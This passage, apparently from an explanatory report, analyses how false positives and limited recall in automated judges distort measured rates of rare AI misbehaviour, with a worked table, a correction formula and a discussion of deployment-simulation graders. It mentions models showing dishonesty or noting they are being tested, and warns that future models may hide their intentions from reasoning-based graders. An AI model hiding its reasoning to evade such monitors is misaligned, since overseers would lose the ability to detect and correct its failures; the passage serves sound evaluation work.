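When p is tiny, the second term is almost exactly f. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 10,000 therefore gives a measured rate of at least about one in 10,000, even for a failure that never happens. The next table assumes a true rate of one in 100,000, a recall of 80%, and a million transcripts, so the judge correctly flags eight.

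| Judge's false positive rate | False alarms | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 9,300 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 56,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 111,000 | 89% |

Only in the last row does the measured rate mostly reflect the model's behaviour. In the first, it is 100 times too high.

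In principle, a developer can correct for the judge's errors by solving the equation for p:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

This requires an estimate of f whose error is much smaller than the rate itself. Suppose the developer tests the judge on 10,000 transcripts known to be clean, and it raises one false alarm. The 95% interval for f runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, so the corrected estimate for a one-in-100,000 failure could be from zero to several times the true rate.

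Having people read the flagged transcripts works better. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, about 108 of a million transcripts are flagged, and one person can read those in a day and keep the eight real failures.

Reading the flagged transcripts doesn't show which failures the judge missed. In this example, two failures remain among nearly a million unflagged transcripts, too few to find by reading at random. A developer can estimate recall by adding transcripts that contain known failures and counting how many the judge flags. The estimate applies only to similar failures, and the Claude Opus 4.6 example suggests that recall can be close to zero for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described.

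Deployment simulation has a related weakness. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to the simulated and real responses, so if a grader made the same mistakes on both, the forecasts would match the measured rates even though both were wrong. They validated their graders but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. The lowest of the 20 rates for GPT-5.4 was 2.2 per 100,000, for reasoning that mentioned being tested. A grader that wrongly flagged one response in 45,000 could have produced that entire rate.

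Shared errors matter less for the direction of a change. If the judge has the same recall and false positive rate for two models, the one that fails more often still has the higher measured rate on average, but the relative difference looks smaller than it is. For example, suppose the true rates are 1 and 5 per 100,000, and the judge has perfect recall but raises ten false alarms per 100,000. The measured rates are then 11 and 15, so a fivefold increase looks like an increase of about a third.

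A judge's recall can also change over time. Many of Williams and colleagues' graders look for signs of dishonesty in the model's written reasoning, and the researchers warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The graders would then miss more cases, so the measured rates would fall even if the models were no more honest.
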